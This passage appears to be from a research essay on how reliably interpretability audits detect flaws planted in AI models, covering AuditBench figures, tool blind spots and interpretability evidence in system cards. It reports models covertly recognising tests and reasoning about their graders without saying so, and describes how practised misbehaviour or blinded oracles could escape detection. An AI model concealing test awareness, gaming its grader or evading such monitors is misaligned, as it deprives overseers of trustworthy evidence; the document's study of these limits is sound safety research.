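The audit reduced the risk from 10% to 5.6%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, where the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, the risk would fall only to 8%. An audit would have to find about 91% of flaws to bring the risk below 1%.

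Outside tools face the same arithmetic. The best one on AuditBench, with a success rate of 58%, would reduce the risk to about 4.5%.

Even these figures overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent on AuditBench made ten guesses, and a program given the answer checked whether any of them was right. A real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe. All 56 models also had a planted flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

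Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own method. They wrote that finding no problem would probably justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because there was a significant chance they had missed one.

Some flaws are also harder for interpretability tools to detect than others. The Jacobian lens detects concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In Sonnet 4.5, these account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might become automatic and never appear in the lens. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present in the activations from whether an activation oracle can express it, and describes oracles that training has left blind to specific concepts.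 An auditor who asked such an oracle about one of those concepts could wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

Developers now include evidence from inside models in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 mainly for questions that nobody can check independently, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so or took its grader into account. Most of these findings come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

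During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, natural language autoencoders revealed that the model was reasoning about grading in training transcripts where it had written nothing about it. An AI judge that read only those transcripts would have had no direct sign that the model was taking its grader into account.

Researchers can test a tool's readings indirectly even when they can't check any single one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder's readings mentioned awareness of being tested more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the readings reflect something real. But it doesn't establish how often a model recognises a test without the readings showing it, which a developer would need to know to rule out test awareness.
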